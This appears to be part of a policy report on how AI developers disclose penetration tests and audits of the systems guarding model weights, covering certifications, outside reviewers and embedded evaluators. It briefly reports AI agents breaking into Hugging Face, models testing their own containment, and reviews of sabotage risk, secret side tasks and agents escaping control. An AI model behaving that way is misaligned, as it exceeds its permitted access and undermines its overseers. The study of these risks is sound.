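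A threshold is still needed despite these objections. Without one, a developer can treat any result as reassuring. It can say that its defences work if the team fails to get in, and that the test was useful if the team succeeds, because the company has now fixed the weakness it found.

### What the AI Safety Index covers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on their safety practices. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F, after falling from fourth place to seventh. The index does not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

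None of the index's 37 indicators is named for information security. The closest is "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities", in the group on external testing. The other two indicators in that group concern safety evaluations of models, so the institute's praise for OpenAI's "strong external testing" is not evidence about SpecterOps or the company's network. Security may also count towards "risk treatment", one of four indicators that share their names with the four parts of the study by Stelling and colleagues. In that study, "risk treatment" includes protection of the weights. But a company's grade for its safety framework combines all four indicators, and each reviewer chose how to weight them.

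Seven outside experts gave the grades, using public material collected up to June 3, 2026, and a survey that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The survey asked about whistleblowing, outside safety tests before release, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. The institute prints all the evidence in the appendices, so the reviewers had no confidential penetration test reports. A high grade therefore doesn't mean that someone has privately checked a company's network, and xAI could have a strong network despite its F. The evidence predates xAI's June framework and OpenAI's security changes that summer.

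### The developers compared

The table lists the main statements about infrastructure tests and repeats Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores from the earlier tables. A dash, unlike a 0, means there was too little to score. Amazon's and Meta's full frameworks may well mention tests that METR's excerpts leave out.

| Developer and statement | Kind | Target | Tester | Access | Attacker | Timing | Findings | Repairs | Total |
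|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: own models attack the research containment | Standing practice | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| OpenAI: simulated attacks by SpecterOps | Standing practice | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Anthropic: outside audits of the initial ASL-3 design | Past audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI: yearly outside penetration test of the application | Standing practice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
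| Anthropic: regular work with penetration testers | Standing practice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Microsoft: red-teaming, with third parties "where appropriate" | Requirement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind: penetration testing of Google's infrastructure | Standing practice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind: red-teaming at Security Level 2+ | Possible measure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
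| Cohere: penetration tests and bug bounties | Listed measure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Amazon, Meta, NVIDIA, G42 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The item on findings has the fewest points, with only one, for an audit, so none of the companies reports what an attacker found in the tests listed here. The METR staff member's attack on Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents is the published exception. It found several vulnerabilities but was not an attempt to steal weights. The items on repairs and starting access have two points each.

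A statement that combined the best wording on each item from these rows would score 10, while the median row scores 3. The idea of combining best practice comes from Stelling and colleagues. The combined statement would score 8 without OpenAI's tests of its own containment, which concern a model getting out, not a thief getting in. Most of the missing details have therefore already been published by at least one competitor. One exception is the date of the most recent test, which none of these companies gives for an outside attempt to reach its weights.

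## Certificates, confidential test reports and the case for secrecy

Developers that leave such details out of their public statements often refer readers to a trust portal, where customers can request certificates and audit reports. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it reported holding SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2 credentials. A company can hold all four even if no outsider has ever tried to copy its model weights.

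### What the four credentials cover

| Credential | Who issues it | What they examine | Period | Outside penetration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | An accounting firm | Whether the controls on a described system were well designed and worked | Usually 3 to 12 months | One way to meet a requirement |
| ISO 27001 | An accredited certification body | How the company manages information security | Three years, with yearly checks | One way to meet a requirement |
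| ISO 42001 | An accredited certification body | How the company manages its AI systems | Three years, with yearly checks | Not required |
| CSA STAR Level 2 | An accounting firm or certification body | SOC 2 or ISO 27001, plus a list of cloud controls | Same as the underlying audit | Required, but the company sets scope and frequency |

SOC 2 is a report, not a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single day, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. Under its *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), a company can commission a report on the whole organisation or just one part of it. One criterion requires the company to evaluate whether its controls are working. AICPA's notes on the criteria, called "points of focus", mention penetration testing as one kind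 of evaluation among several. As the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) explains, these notes are considerations, not criteria, so a company can pass without a penetration test.

Developers usually keep their SOC 2 reports confidential, but METR has put its own on its website. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type 1 report by the audit firm Insight Assurance on the platform where METR runs its evaluations. METR's description of the platform includes "penetration tests over the production environment" among its security commitments, but none of the controls listed in the final part of the report is a penetration test. For the criterion on evaluations, METR lists yearly self-assessments, yearly risk assessments, reviews of suppliers and continuous automated scans. The auditor gave a clean opinion. The criterion allows this, so a frontier developer could also pass without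 listing a penetration test among its controls.

That report excludes METR's developer sandboxes, its non-production accounts and the Amazon data centres that host the platform. The auditor assumed that Amazon's controls worked and did not examine them. If an AI developer's report had the same exclusions, the auditor might never look at the research clusters used to train unreleased models.

ISO 27001 requires a company to assess its security risks, choose controls to deal with them, audit itself and correct what it finds. The company explains its choice of controls in a "statement of applicability", which customers can ask to see. One control concerns technical vulnerabilities. A company may use penetration tests to find them, but it may also rely on scanning and installing updates promptly. ISO 42001 applies the same kind of management to AI, including a system's effects on people and the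 quality of its data. Anthropic says Schellman, an accredited certification body, issued its ISO 42001 certificate.

CSA STAR comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. At Level 1, the company fills in a questionnaire about itself, and at Level 2 an outside auditor checks the company against the association's list of 197 cloud controls. One of these controls calls for procedures for periodic penetration tests by independent third parties (Cloud Security Alliance, *Implementing CCM*, 2025). It was numbered TVM-06 in version 4.0 of the list and has the newer number TVM-07 in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *TVM-07*.

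STAR Level 2 therefore comes closest to requiring an outside attack, but it doesn't specify how often one has to happen. In *Clarification on TVM-06 Penetration Test Frequency*, Bharathi (2022), a compliance specialist, asked whether a provider with 50 products could test them in batches, testing each one every three years. A programme manager at the association replied that the control sets no fixed interval and that an auditor looks for a process for deciding the frequency. He didn't say whether three years was reasonable.

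A developer could hold all four credentials, and a reader still could not tell from them whether a skilled thief could steal its model weights. Suppose its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate cover the service through which customers use its models. To meet the STAR control, it hires a firm each year to attack that service from outside, looking for ways one customer could read another's conversations. The firm never gets an employee's account and never tries to reach the weights. Every auditor could properly approve this. The credentials would still be useful, since an auditor who samples access requests may discover that former employees can still log in to servers that hold weights.

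### Looking up a developer's documents

A check of Anthropic's four credentials shows why the date of a claim matters. Anthropic's support page for business customers lists SOC 2 Type 1 and 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, but not STAR. *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance's public register, has only one entry, for ISO 42001, dated October 21, 2025. Anthropic may hold STAR Level 2 without a public entry, or may have let it lapse. An outsider can't tell which, but can ask Anthropic for the certificate and its expiry date.

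OpenAI's STAR entry is at Level 1, and the badge on its *Security & privacy* page is labelled "Self-Assessment". On the same page, the company writes that its business products "have been evaluated by" the registry, which sounds like an outside check.

According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its latest SOC 2 Type 2 report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, a full year, up from six months in the previous report. The period ended shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists ten products and the audits that cover each. All are customer products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The list doesn't include the research clusters. The servers behind the API hold copies of the weights, so the auditors may have examined some of the relevant controls.

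The public part of OpenAI's portal mentions a bug bounty but no penetration test. A separate page, *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, describes regular audits of OpenAI's infrastructure by independent third parties, "including red team and adversarial assessments". This earns 3 points, one each for the target, the tester and the timing. The page at least makes clear that outsiders do the red-teaming, which OpenAI's two frameworks leave unclear.

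A better clue is on Salesforce's website, where the *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* for OpenAI offers a document that describes the tests and their scope but omits the findings. The reporting dates are December 11 to 15, 2023. If the test took place on those dates, it lasted one working week and is now almost three years old. OpenAI may well have given customers newer summaries through its own portal. The web page itself scores 3 points, two for the dates and one for identifying OpenAI as the target. Salesforce also writes that the company tracks and resolves the weaknesses found, but this scores no points because the same sentence appears in Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* for an unrelated sales product.

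Google publishes the clearest information on scope. In a table dated July 16, 2026, Google Cloud marks every product that its penetration testing report covers. It marks the Gemini app but not "Generative AI on Vertex AI", a service through which businesses use Google's models. The gap may only reflect a change of names, since the similar "Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform" is marked. Google keeps earlier versions of the table going back to 2017, so readers can see when it added or removed a product. But the table covers products that Google sells, so it leaves out the storage where Google DeepMind's researchers keep unreleased models.

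| Developer | Credentials listed | Public information about penetration tests | Who can get the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Types 1 and 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 | None on its support page | Anyone can ask through the Trust Portal |
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2, several ISO certificates including 27001 and 42001, STAR Level 1, FedRAMP for two government products | "Regular" outside assessments; a summary from December 2023 on Salesforce's site | Portal users who log in; on Salesforce's site, people who accept confidentiality terms |
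| Google | SOC 1, 2 and 3 and ISO certificates, listed by product | Which products the report covers | Customers, on request |
| xAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | A yearly outside test of the application | Customers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement |

On these pages, none of the four developers names the firm that carried out a penetration test. Amazon and Microsoft provide audit reports through similar customer portals, AWS Artifact and the Service Trust Portal. Readers should again check that a document covers the company's own AI models.

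Anyone can view OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate, which should show the certified scope. According to Google Cloud's *SOC 3*, a SOC 3 report is also public and has the same scope as the SOC 2 report, though companies normally leave out the auditor's individual tests.

Customers can see more than the public but can't share it. The terms in Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* for OpenAI bind anyone who opens the document, along with their employer. A journalist who accepts such terms may therefore be unable to write about the report. Asking the developer directly is often better because the answer comes without conditions.

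### Questions to put to a developer

Journalists can use the seven items of the specificity score as questions for the press office, and customers can check the answers against the documents.

| Item | Question | Where a customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| What was tested | Did the last outside test include the servers that store the weights of your most capable model, including unreleased ones? | The scope page of the test summary; the system boundaries in the SOC 2 report |
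| Who tested | Which firm did it, and does it also sell you any of the defences it tested? | The cover page of the test summary |
| Starting access | Did the testers start outside the company or with an employee's account? | The description of the method |
| Attacker | Whom did they imitate, and was copying the weights their goal? | The agreement on what the testers were allowed to do |
| Timing | When did the test start and end, and how many people worked on it? | The dates and staffing in the test summary |
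| Findings | Did they reach their goal, and when did your staff notice them? | The list of weaknesses by severity |
| Repairs | How many serious weaknesses are still open, and has the firm tested the repairs? | A remediation letter or the report on a second test |

Some of these questions are already routine between companies. Google's *Penetration Testing Guidelines* ask suppliers whether a test took place in the past 12 months, whether an outside firm did it, and whether it covered every system that serves Google. They also ask whether the effort matched the number of systems and whether the testers used manual methods, because an automated scan can be labeled a penetration test. A supplier that offered a five-day test from December 2023 would fail the first question. Suppliers answer in confidence, so Google isn't demanding that they publish anything. Still, a company that asks its suppliers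 these questions should easily understand them when its own customers ask.

A customer with access to a SOC 2 Type 2 report can search the list of controls for "penetration". If the developer lists a yearly test as a control, the auditor has normally asked for the latest test report and checked its date and whether anyone followed up on the results. That is good evidence that the test happened. The auditor does not judge whether the testers were any good, and usually does not choose what they attacked.

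### The argument for withholding details

Developers keep test reports secret for three main reasons. The findings could help attackers, contracts prevent the testers from talking, and some weaknesses take a long time to fix.

The strongest argument for secrecy is that a full report of a successful attack comes close to being a set of instructions, since it includes the account the testers used, the server they reached and the order of their steps. According to its page *Can you provide a copy of your most recent penetration test executive summary*, the AI company AssemblyAI gives customers its latest external test. It withholds its "credentialed" tests, in which the testers have a valid login, because the reports are too detailed about its production systems. A reader would learn the most about insider threats from these tests. AssemblyAI still discloses that it carries them out, and a company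 that shares no part of a report can do the same.

Secrecy is more useful for some details of a security test than for others. The brand of the login system in front of the weight servers might help an attacker, and no reader needs it. Naming those servers as the target wouldn't help an attacker, and neither would saying that the test began with an ordinary engineer's laptop, since criminals already try to get hold of engineers' laptops.

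Naming the simulated attacker carries a small risk. If a developer has tested only against outside criminals, a clever insider can infer that it hasn't tested against insiders. Anthropic has accepted a similar risk by publishing which attackers its standard leaves out. If a developer announces a test's date in advance, staff behave differently and a real intruder could pass for one of the testers. Publishing the month only after the test has ended avoids both problems.

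Naming the testing firm can make it a target. The firm keeps a record of its client's weaknesses, and thieves may break in or bribe its staff to get it. But OpenAI has named SpecterOps, Cathedral and Hacktron, and testing firms often advertise their clients. A developer can reduce the risk by having the firm delete its working files before the announcement. If that isn't enough, the developer can withhold the name and lose one point.

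Findings are the most sensitive part of a test report, and a blanket refusal to publish them also withholds the most information. Developers could disclose the number of weaknesses, their severity and how long staff took to notice the intruders without describing the attack. However, if developers had to publish the number of serious findings and newspapers ranked them by it, each would have a reason to hire less aggressive testers or allow them less time. Readers can partly guard against this by comparing how much access testers started with and how long the tests lasted.

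The contract explains well why the tester stays silent, but it is a poor explanation for the developer's silence, because the confidentiality clause mainly protects the developer, which can agree to release what it likes. The tester may still object to selective quotation, since a developer could publish one favorable sentence from a damning report. They could avoid this by agreeing on a summary in advance. Similar restrictions apply to audits. METR's auditor wrote that only the specified parties should use the report, but METR published the whole document anyway.

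A developer has reason to delay publishing the details of a weakness it hasn't fixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A frontier developer may need longer if it has to rebuild part of its network. In the meantime it can say that one serious weakness is still unfixed without saying where, since attackers already assume there is at least one.

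A developer that withholds information can say in a sentence what kind of information it left out and why. Someone who sees the full text, such as a regulator or a reviewer of an unredacted risk report, can then check whether the explanation is true.

### What other fields disclose

Some software companies far smaller than the frontier developers list their tests by name. Anvilogic's *Trust Center* lists a "2026 Annual Penetration Test Report" and a letter on repairs, both available on request from the company, which sells security software. *Security and Compliance*, from the AI company Nomic, lists an external test report. Visitors can see the year of Anvilogic's test without requesting the report, but OpenAI's public portal doesn't show even the year.

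The *Trust Center* of Wolfia, another software company, says that independent experts test its web application and API at least once a year, and that the latest test "closed with zero open findings after remediation". This scores 5, one point each for the target, the tester, the timing, the findings and the repairs. OpenAI's statement about SpecterOps also scores 5. Wolfia doesn't name the testing firm, but it does report an outcome. Wolfia has much less to protect than a frontier developer, but publishing such a statement would be no harder for a larger company.

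The US government goes further with FedRAMP, its approval programme for cloud services used by federal agencies. Under its traditional rules, an accredited independent assessor carries out a penetration test before approval and again every year. The rules build on CA-8, a control in the US government's catalogue. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CA-8 Penetration Testing* reproduces an older version of the control, in which a standard test starts with an analysis based on full knowledge of the target. Agencies see the report, while the public sees which services are approved, at what level, and which assessor examined them.

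OpenAI lists two products for government customers as covered at FedRAMP's Low and Moderate levels. That could mean that an assessor has tested them by attacking them, but FedRAMP also has a newer route, called 20x, that relies more on automated evidence, so a reader should check which route the products took. Either way, the approval covers the service for agencies, not the research network.

The closest parallel to testing defences against weight theft may be the European Union's rules for testing banks. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms that supervisors select to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. The testers use intelligence about the firm to imitate real attackers who might target it, and they attack the live systems behind its critical functions. The attack phase lasts at least twelve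 weeks, and only a small group inside the firm knows about it. Afterwards the firm gives its supervisor a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the problems, and the supervisor issues an attestation that the test followed the rules.

Supervisors devised the attestation so that authorities in other countries could accept the result without a second test. It is not public, so bank customers learn little more than AI users do. But it lets a third party with the full results confirm that a demanding test took place without disclosing the weaknesses it found. The same arrangement would work for a test of the systems that store model weights if the confirming body could see the report and had no stake in the result.

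A few companies publish the reports themselves. Mullvad, a Swedish provider of virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet traffic, has published reports by outside firms on its apps and servers. They list individual weaknesses with severity ratings. The company has stayed in business, and customers can see what the testers found, what they missed and how Mullvad responded. Mullvad differs from AI developers in that much of its software is open to inspection, its customers pay for privacy and want proof of it, and its servers are designed to hold little worth stealing, unlike servers that store a model's weights. Its example supports publishing findings after repairs, but does not show that a frontier developer should publish the full report.

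### A model statement

The following statement uses an invented firm, Harrow Vale, and contains the details that are cheap to disclose.

> From April 13 to June 5, 2026, six testers from the security firm Harrow Vale tried to copy the weights of our most capable models, including one we had not released. They started with the laptop and account of a research engineer who had no access to the weights, and they acted as an employee bribed by a criminal group. Our security staff did not know about the exercise. The testers did not copy any weights, and our staff noticed them on the ninth day. Harrow Vale reported one critical weakness, three serious ones and eleven minor ones. By September 1, we had fixed the critical weakness and two of the serious ones, and Harrow Vale had tested the repairs. We expect to fix the last serious weakness by the end of the year. The exercise did not cover physical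 break-ins, our cloud providers' staff or attacks by intelligence services. It was the only outside attempt on our weights in the past twelve months. We are withholding the technical findings because they describe systems still in use. We will report on the next exercise in 2027, whatever the result.

The statement scores 14. It earns 2 points each for identifying the target, the firm, the starting access, the simulated attacker and the dates. The findings earn 2 because Harrow Vale could contradict the number of weaknesses or the day the staff noticed. The repairs earn 2 because they have a date and a second test. A stricter reader might give the findings only 1, for a total of 13, because the statement omits the route the testers took. The invented statement earlier in this reference also scored 14, but it revealed that the testers got in through a forgotten account, while this one gives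 attackers no such detail.

Some sentences add no points but are still useful. The list of exclusions stops readers from treating the result as evidence about spies or burglars. The sentence about the past twelve months means the developer could not hide a worse test without lying. The promise to report on the next exercise makes it harder for the developer to stay silent after a bad result.

A cautious lawyer might remove the firm's name, replace the numbers with "several weaknesses, some of them serious", drop the day on which staff noticed, and shorten the account of repairs to "we have fixed most of them". The tester, the findings and the repairs would then earn 1 point each. The statement as a whole would score 11, still 4 points more than the best of the developers' real statements about infrastructure tests.

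The developer could let Harrow Vale publish a short confirmation of the dates, target and outcome on the firm's own website, to give readers a reason to believe the statement. The firm would disclose nothing that the developer had not already made public.

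## Reviewers who are given inside access

A testing firm that confirms the outcome of its own test is vouching for its own work. A developer can also let someone who took no part in the test read the full report under a confidentiality agreement. That reviewer can then publish a verdict without publishing the report.

Suppose a reviewer checks the model statement in which testers from Harrow Vale failed to copy any weights. She reads the contract to see whether the testers were allowed to attack the weight servers, and compares the full list of weaknesses with the numbers in the statement. She asks the testers, without the developer's staff in the room, whether anyone steered them away from a system. She also looks in the security team's records for the alarm on the ninth day. Her verdict may be only two sentences, saying that the statement is accurate and that nothing in the withheld findings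 would change a reader's view of it. The public then learns whether to believe the developer without attackers learning anything new.

A reviewer's verdict is worth little if she saw only a summary the developer wrote for her, since a summary can omit the same things as the public statement. She also needs to know how break-ins work. An expert on what AI models can do might read the contract for the test and not notice that it excluded the one login system that matters.

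The reviewer must also be free to publish unfavourable findings. If the developer can veto the review, a published favourable verdict still counts, because an honest reviewer would have written the same thing without the veto. But when no review is published, it is hard to tell whether there was none or the developer blocked a bad one, and a developer that commissions several reviews can publish only the most favourable. It helps if the reviewer may announce the review when it starts, because the public can then ask for the verdict if none appears.

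Independence is harder to define, because a reviewer who wants access again next year has a reason to soften her criticism even if nobody pays her. Readers can still usefully ask who pays her, how much of her income comes from AI developers, and whether her colleagues own shares in the company or hope to work there.

### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives outside reviewers of the company's risk reports good terms on access and publication. Anthropic promises to send reviewers each report within a week of sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to black out only what the law or its legal rights require. It asks for a public commentary within 30 days. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, but otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the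 review.

Reviewers must also assess the redactions without revealing what they hide. Anthropic asks them whether its stated reasons for redacting are sound, whether it has fairly weighed its own interests against the public's, and whether any hidden passage bears on their disagreements with the report. Outsiders most need the answer to the last question. For example, a reviewer could say in one sentence whether the caveats Anthropic blacked out in its August 2026 list of controls on model weights are trivial.

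To be independent, the reviewing organisation must not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their superiors must not have one either, or a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Reviewers also shouldn't depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation, so a firm that gets 90% of its income from AI developers could still meet this condition.

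Anthropic must get a full review on these terms only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic determines that it could compress two years of the AI progress of 2018 to 2024 into one. A report is significantly redacted if a reasonable outside safety researcher who read only the public version couldn't tell whether they agreed with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted, and employees who have read the full text can object if they think the public version hides too much. In every other case, Anthropic promises only to "work toward a practice" of public outside review.

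The definition of a highly capable model is a poor fit for weight security. It is based on how much a model speeds up research, but the ASL-3 protections exist because a stolen model might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A stolen model can be dangerous long before it can double the pace of AI research. Anthropic could therefore redact everything about how it guards such a model without having to commission a review. The company says that no established organisations or procedures exist for these reviews and that it is treating them as an experiment. That is a fair reason to promise few reviews, but it doesn't explain why the promise should depend on research speed.

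Anthropic's criteria for choosing reviewers have a similar gap. Reviewers need significant experience in evaluating models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and should know how such evaluations can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to have accepted its training. The criteria don't mention computer security skills, even though risk reports have to cover security, so someone who has never read a penetration test report could meet them all. Because the policy allows more than one reviewer, Anthropic could add a security firm without changing it.

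Anthropic also commissions a separate outside review, about once a year, of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy states that this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer might confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time, sent them to the board and gave staff a way to report violations. None of this shows whether the limit on outgoing data would stop a thief, so the review isn't an outside check on security. Version 3.0 doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

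Of the later changes that Anthropic summarises, only the Trust's say in outside reviews is relevant to these rules. According to thezvi, the Trust did not use it for the August report.

### What METR has reviewed

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk documents. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see exactly what would be withheld from the public.

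METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives the most detail about how such a review works. It concerns Claude Opus 4.6 and the risk that a model acting on its own might contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages missing from the public version, and a draft of the review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, partly in a shared chat channel.

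The private answers sometimes raised METR's confidence and sometimes lowered it. METR had doubts about Anthropic's scan for training tasks that reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks but that people had checked those for anything more worrying, and METR downgraded its objection. Anthropic also admitted methodological problems in a test of how well the model carries out secret side tasks. METR concluded that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, but METR also became slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

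METR judged that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It accepted Anthropic's labels on the four passages withheld as intellectual property, though it noted that one was only commercially sensitive. For the fifth, withheld for public safety, it would have preferred a label that also mentioned operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. Readers thus learned what kind of information was missing and that it hardly affected METR's conclusions.

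METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. For example, Anthropic had relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that it probably could or already did, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

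The terms of this review were weaker than those in version 3.0, which took effect during the review. Anthropic could veto publication, and METR wants it to be able only to make redactions in future. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR reworded one minor point as a result of Anthropic's check before publication.

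The review discusses weight security twice. Anthropic had written that some protections against insiders also cover the weights, and that Claude would not get higher permissions than a single insider. METR mostly agreed, but noted that Claude can probably look for a way in at many more points than any one employee. METR rated this a minor issue and dropped it after Anthropic revised the report. METR also agreed that the possibility of the model copying itself out of the company added little risk. METR's list of evidence includes no test of the weight servers, and the review considers threats from a misbehaving model, not from a bribed engineer or a foreign hacker.

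In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey behind it had too few participants and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic planned revisions, but the updated version of the review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), repeats the finding.

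METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but its own evaluations of the model had since provided better evidence, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. A reviewer of weight security wouldn't have these other sources of evidence. Anyone can use a released model and report what it does, but outsiders can't lawfully attack a developer's network without its permission. If a reviewer found the evidence on security inadequate, the public wouldn't know whether the weights were safe.

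A reviewer can address redactions in a brief statement. At the start of *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on its pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions. The study concerns agents that escape the companies' control, so it doesn't establish whether a thief could copy the models' weights.

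### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who works from documents depends on what the developer wrote down. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, usually in the developer's offices. The evaluators could examine live systems, question staff, attend meetings and compare what they see with the written account. Other industries already do this. For example, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

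The researchers count two embedded assessments so far. In the first, in early 2026, METR worked inside Anthropic to test the company's monitoring of its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried out the second at OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did. He promised them ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Under his proposal, the company could remove information that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but could not remove findings merely because they look bad. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access.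 Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing their companies to anything.

OpenAI has since agreed to give four organisations inside access, but the published tasks concern aligning and monitoring models, not protecting the weights. Readers can check whether Anthropic has kept its pledge by looking for the evaluators' names, their terms and their first report. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. At that pace, evaluators who started in the autumn would publish their first report around the turn of the year.

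The pledges may leave out weight security too. For now, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to cover the monitoring of agents inside the company, the restrictions on those agents, and whether models behave as intended. They list weight storage among the systems evaluators could examine, but treat protecting the weights as a later extension. They chose agents first because the danger is urgent and the two early assessments showed that outsiders can study it.

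One objection specific to weight security is that every evaluator with employee-like access is another insider, and Anthropic's own standard doesn't cover insiders who can reach the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, logging, background checks and narrow permissions. They also propose a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, which an ordinary employee may not face. An evaluator can check how well the company guards the weights without having access to them, by reading the access rules, watching staff approve requests and asking a red team to try to steal a dummy file.

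A reviewer's notes are a further risk because a court can order their disclosure. US judges ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the notes on their own systems and by agreeing with the reviewer in advance how she will respond to a court order.

Charnock and colleagues describe four degrees of publication: nothing, a notice that the assessment took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They prefer the detailed report because readers can check the reasoning. For weight security, a summary is better because it can give the scope, the access, the main findings and the evaluator's doubts while leaving out evidence that might guide an attacker. Charnock and colleagues also mention an exit clause that lets a developer block the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the assessment.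 This would attract reluctant companies, but a reader should treat a notice without findings as a warning sign.

### Levels of assurance

Two reviewers can both publish "we found no serious problems" after doing very different amounts of work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. They say auditors should cover the risk of model weights being stolen, among others. The paper also gives its own cost estimates, which are very rough.

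| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see or do | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Model access, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Extensive records, samples of logs, interviews across several teams | Problems in systems they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
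| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, several independent audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

When checking a limit on outgoing data, an AAL-1 auditor might report that the documents describe the limit and that the engineers in charge gave a consistent account of it. An AAL-2 auditor would sample several months of traffic records and check whether anyone had switched the limit off. An AAL-3 auditor would monitor the limit continuously and could inspect any other route out of the network. An AAL-4 auditor would also consider that the company might have faked the records.

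Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the highest level reached in current practice, and count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits to reach it. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they estimated that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Published reviews of claims about model-weight security haven't reached even AAL-1. In its reviews, METR examines other dangers and largely takes Anthropic's account of its security controls as given. Private audits may go deeper. A SOC 2 Type 2 auditor examines several months of records, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but the audit usually covers customer products and the report is confidential. Anthropic has also published too little about the scope and method of the outside audits of its ASL-3 controls for a reader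 to assign them a level.

This is partly because third-party assessment developed with a focus on models. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors mostly test what models can do, often with no more access than an ordinary user, and pay much less attention to how companies are run. Model tests are also easier to start with, because a developer can let outsiders test a model without giving them access to its network. Anthropic's criteria for reviewers show the same emphasis on models.

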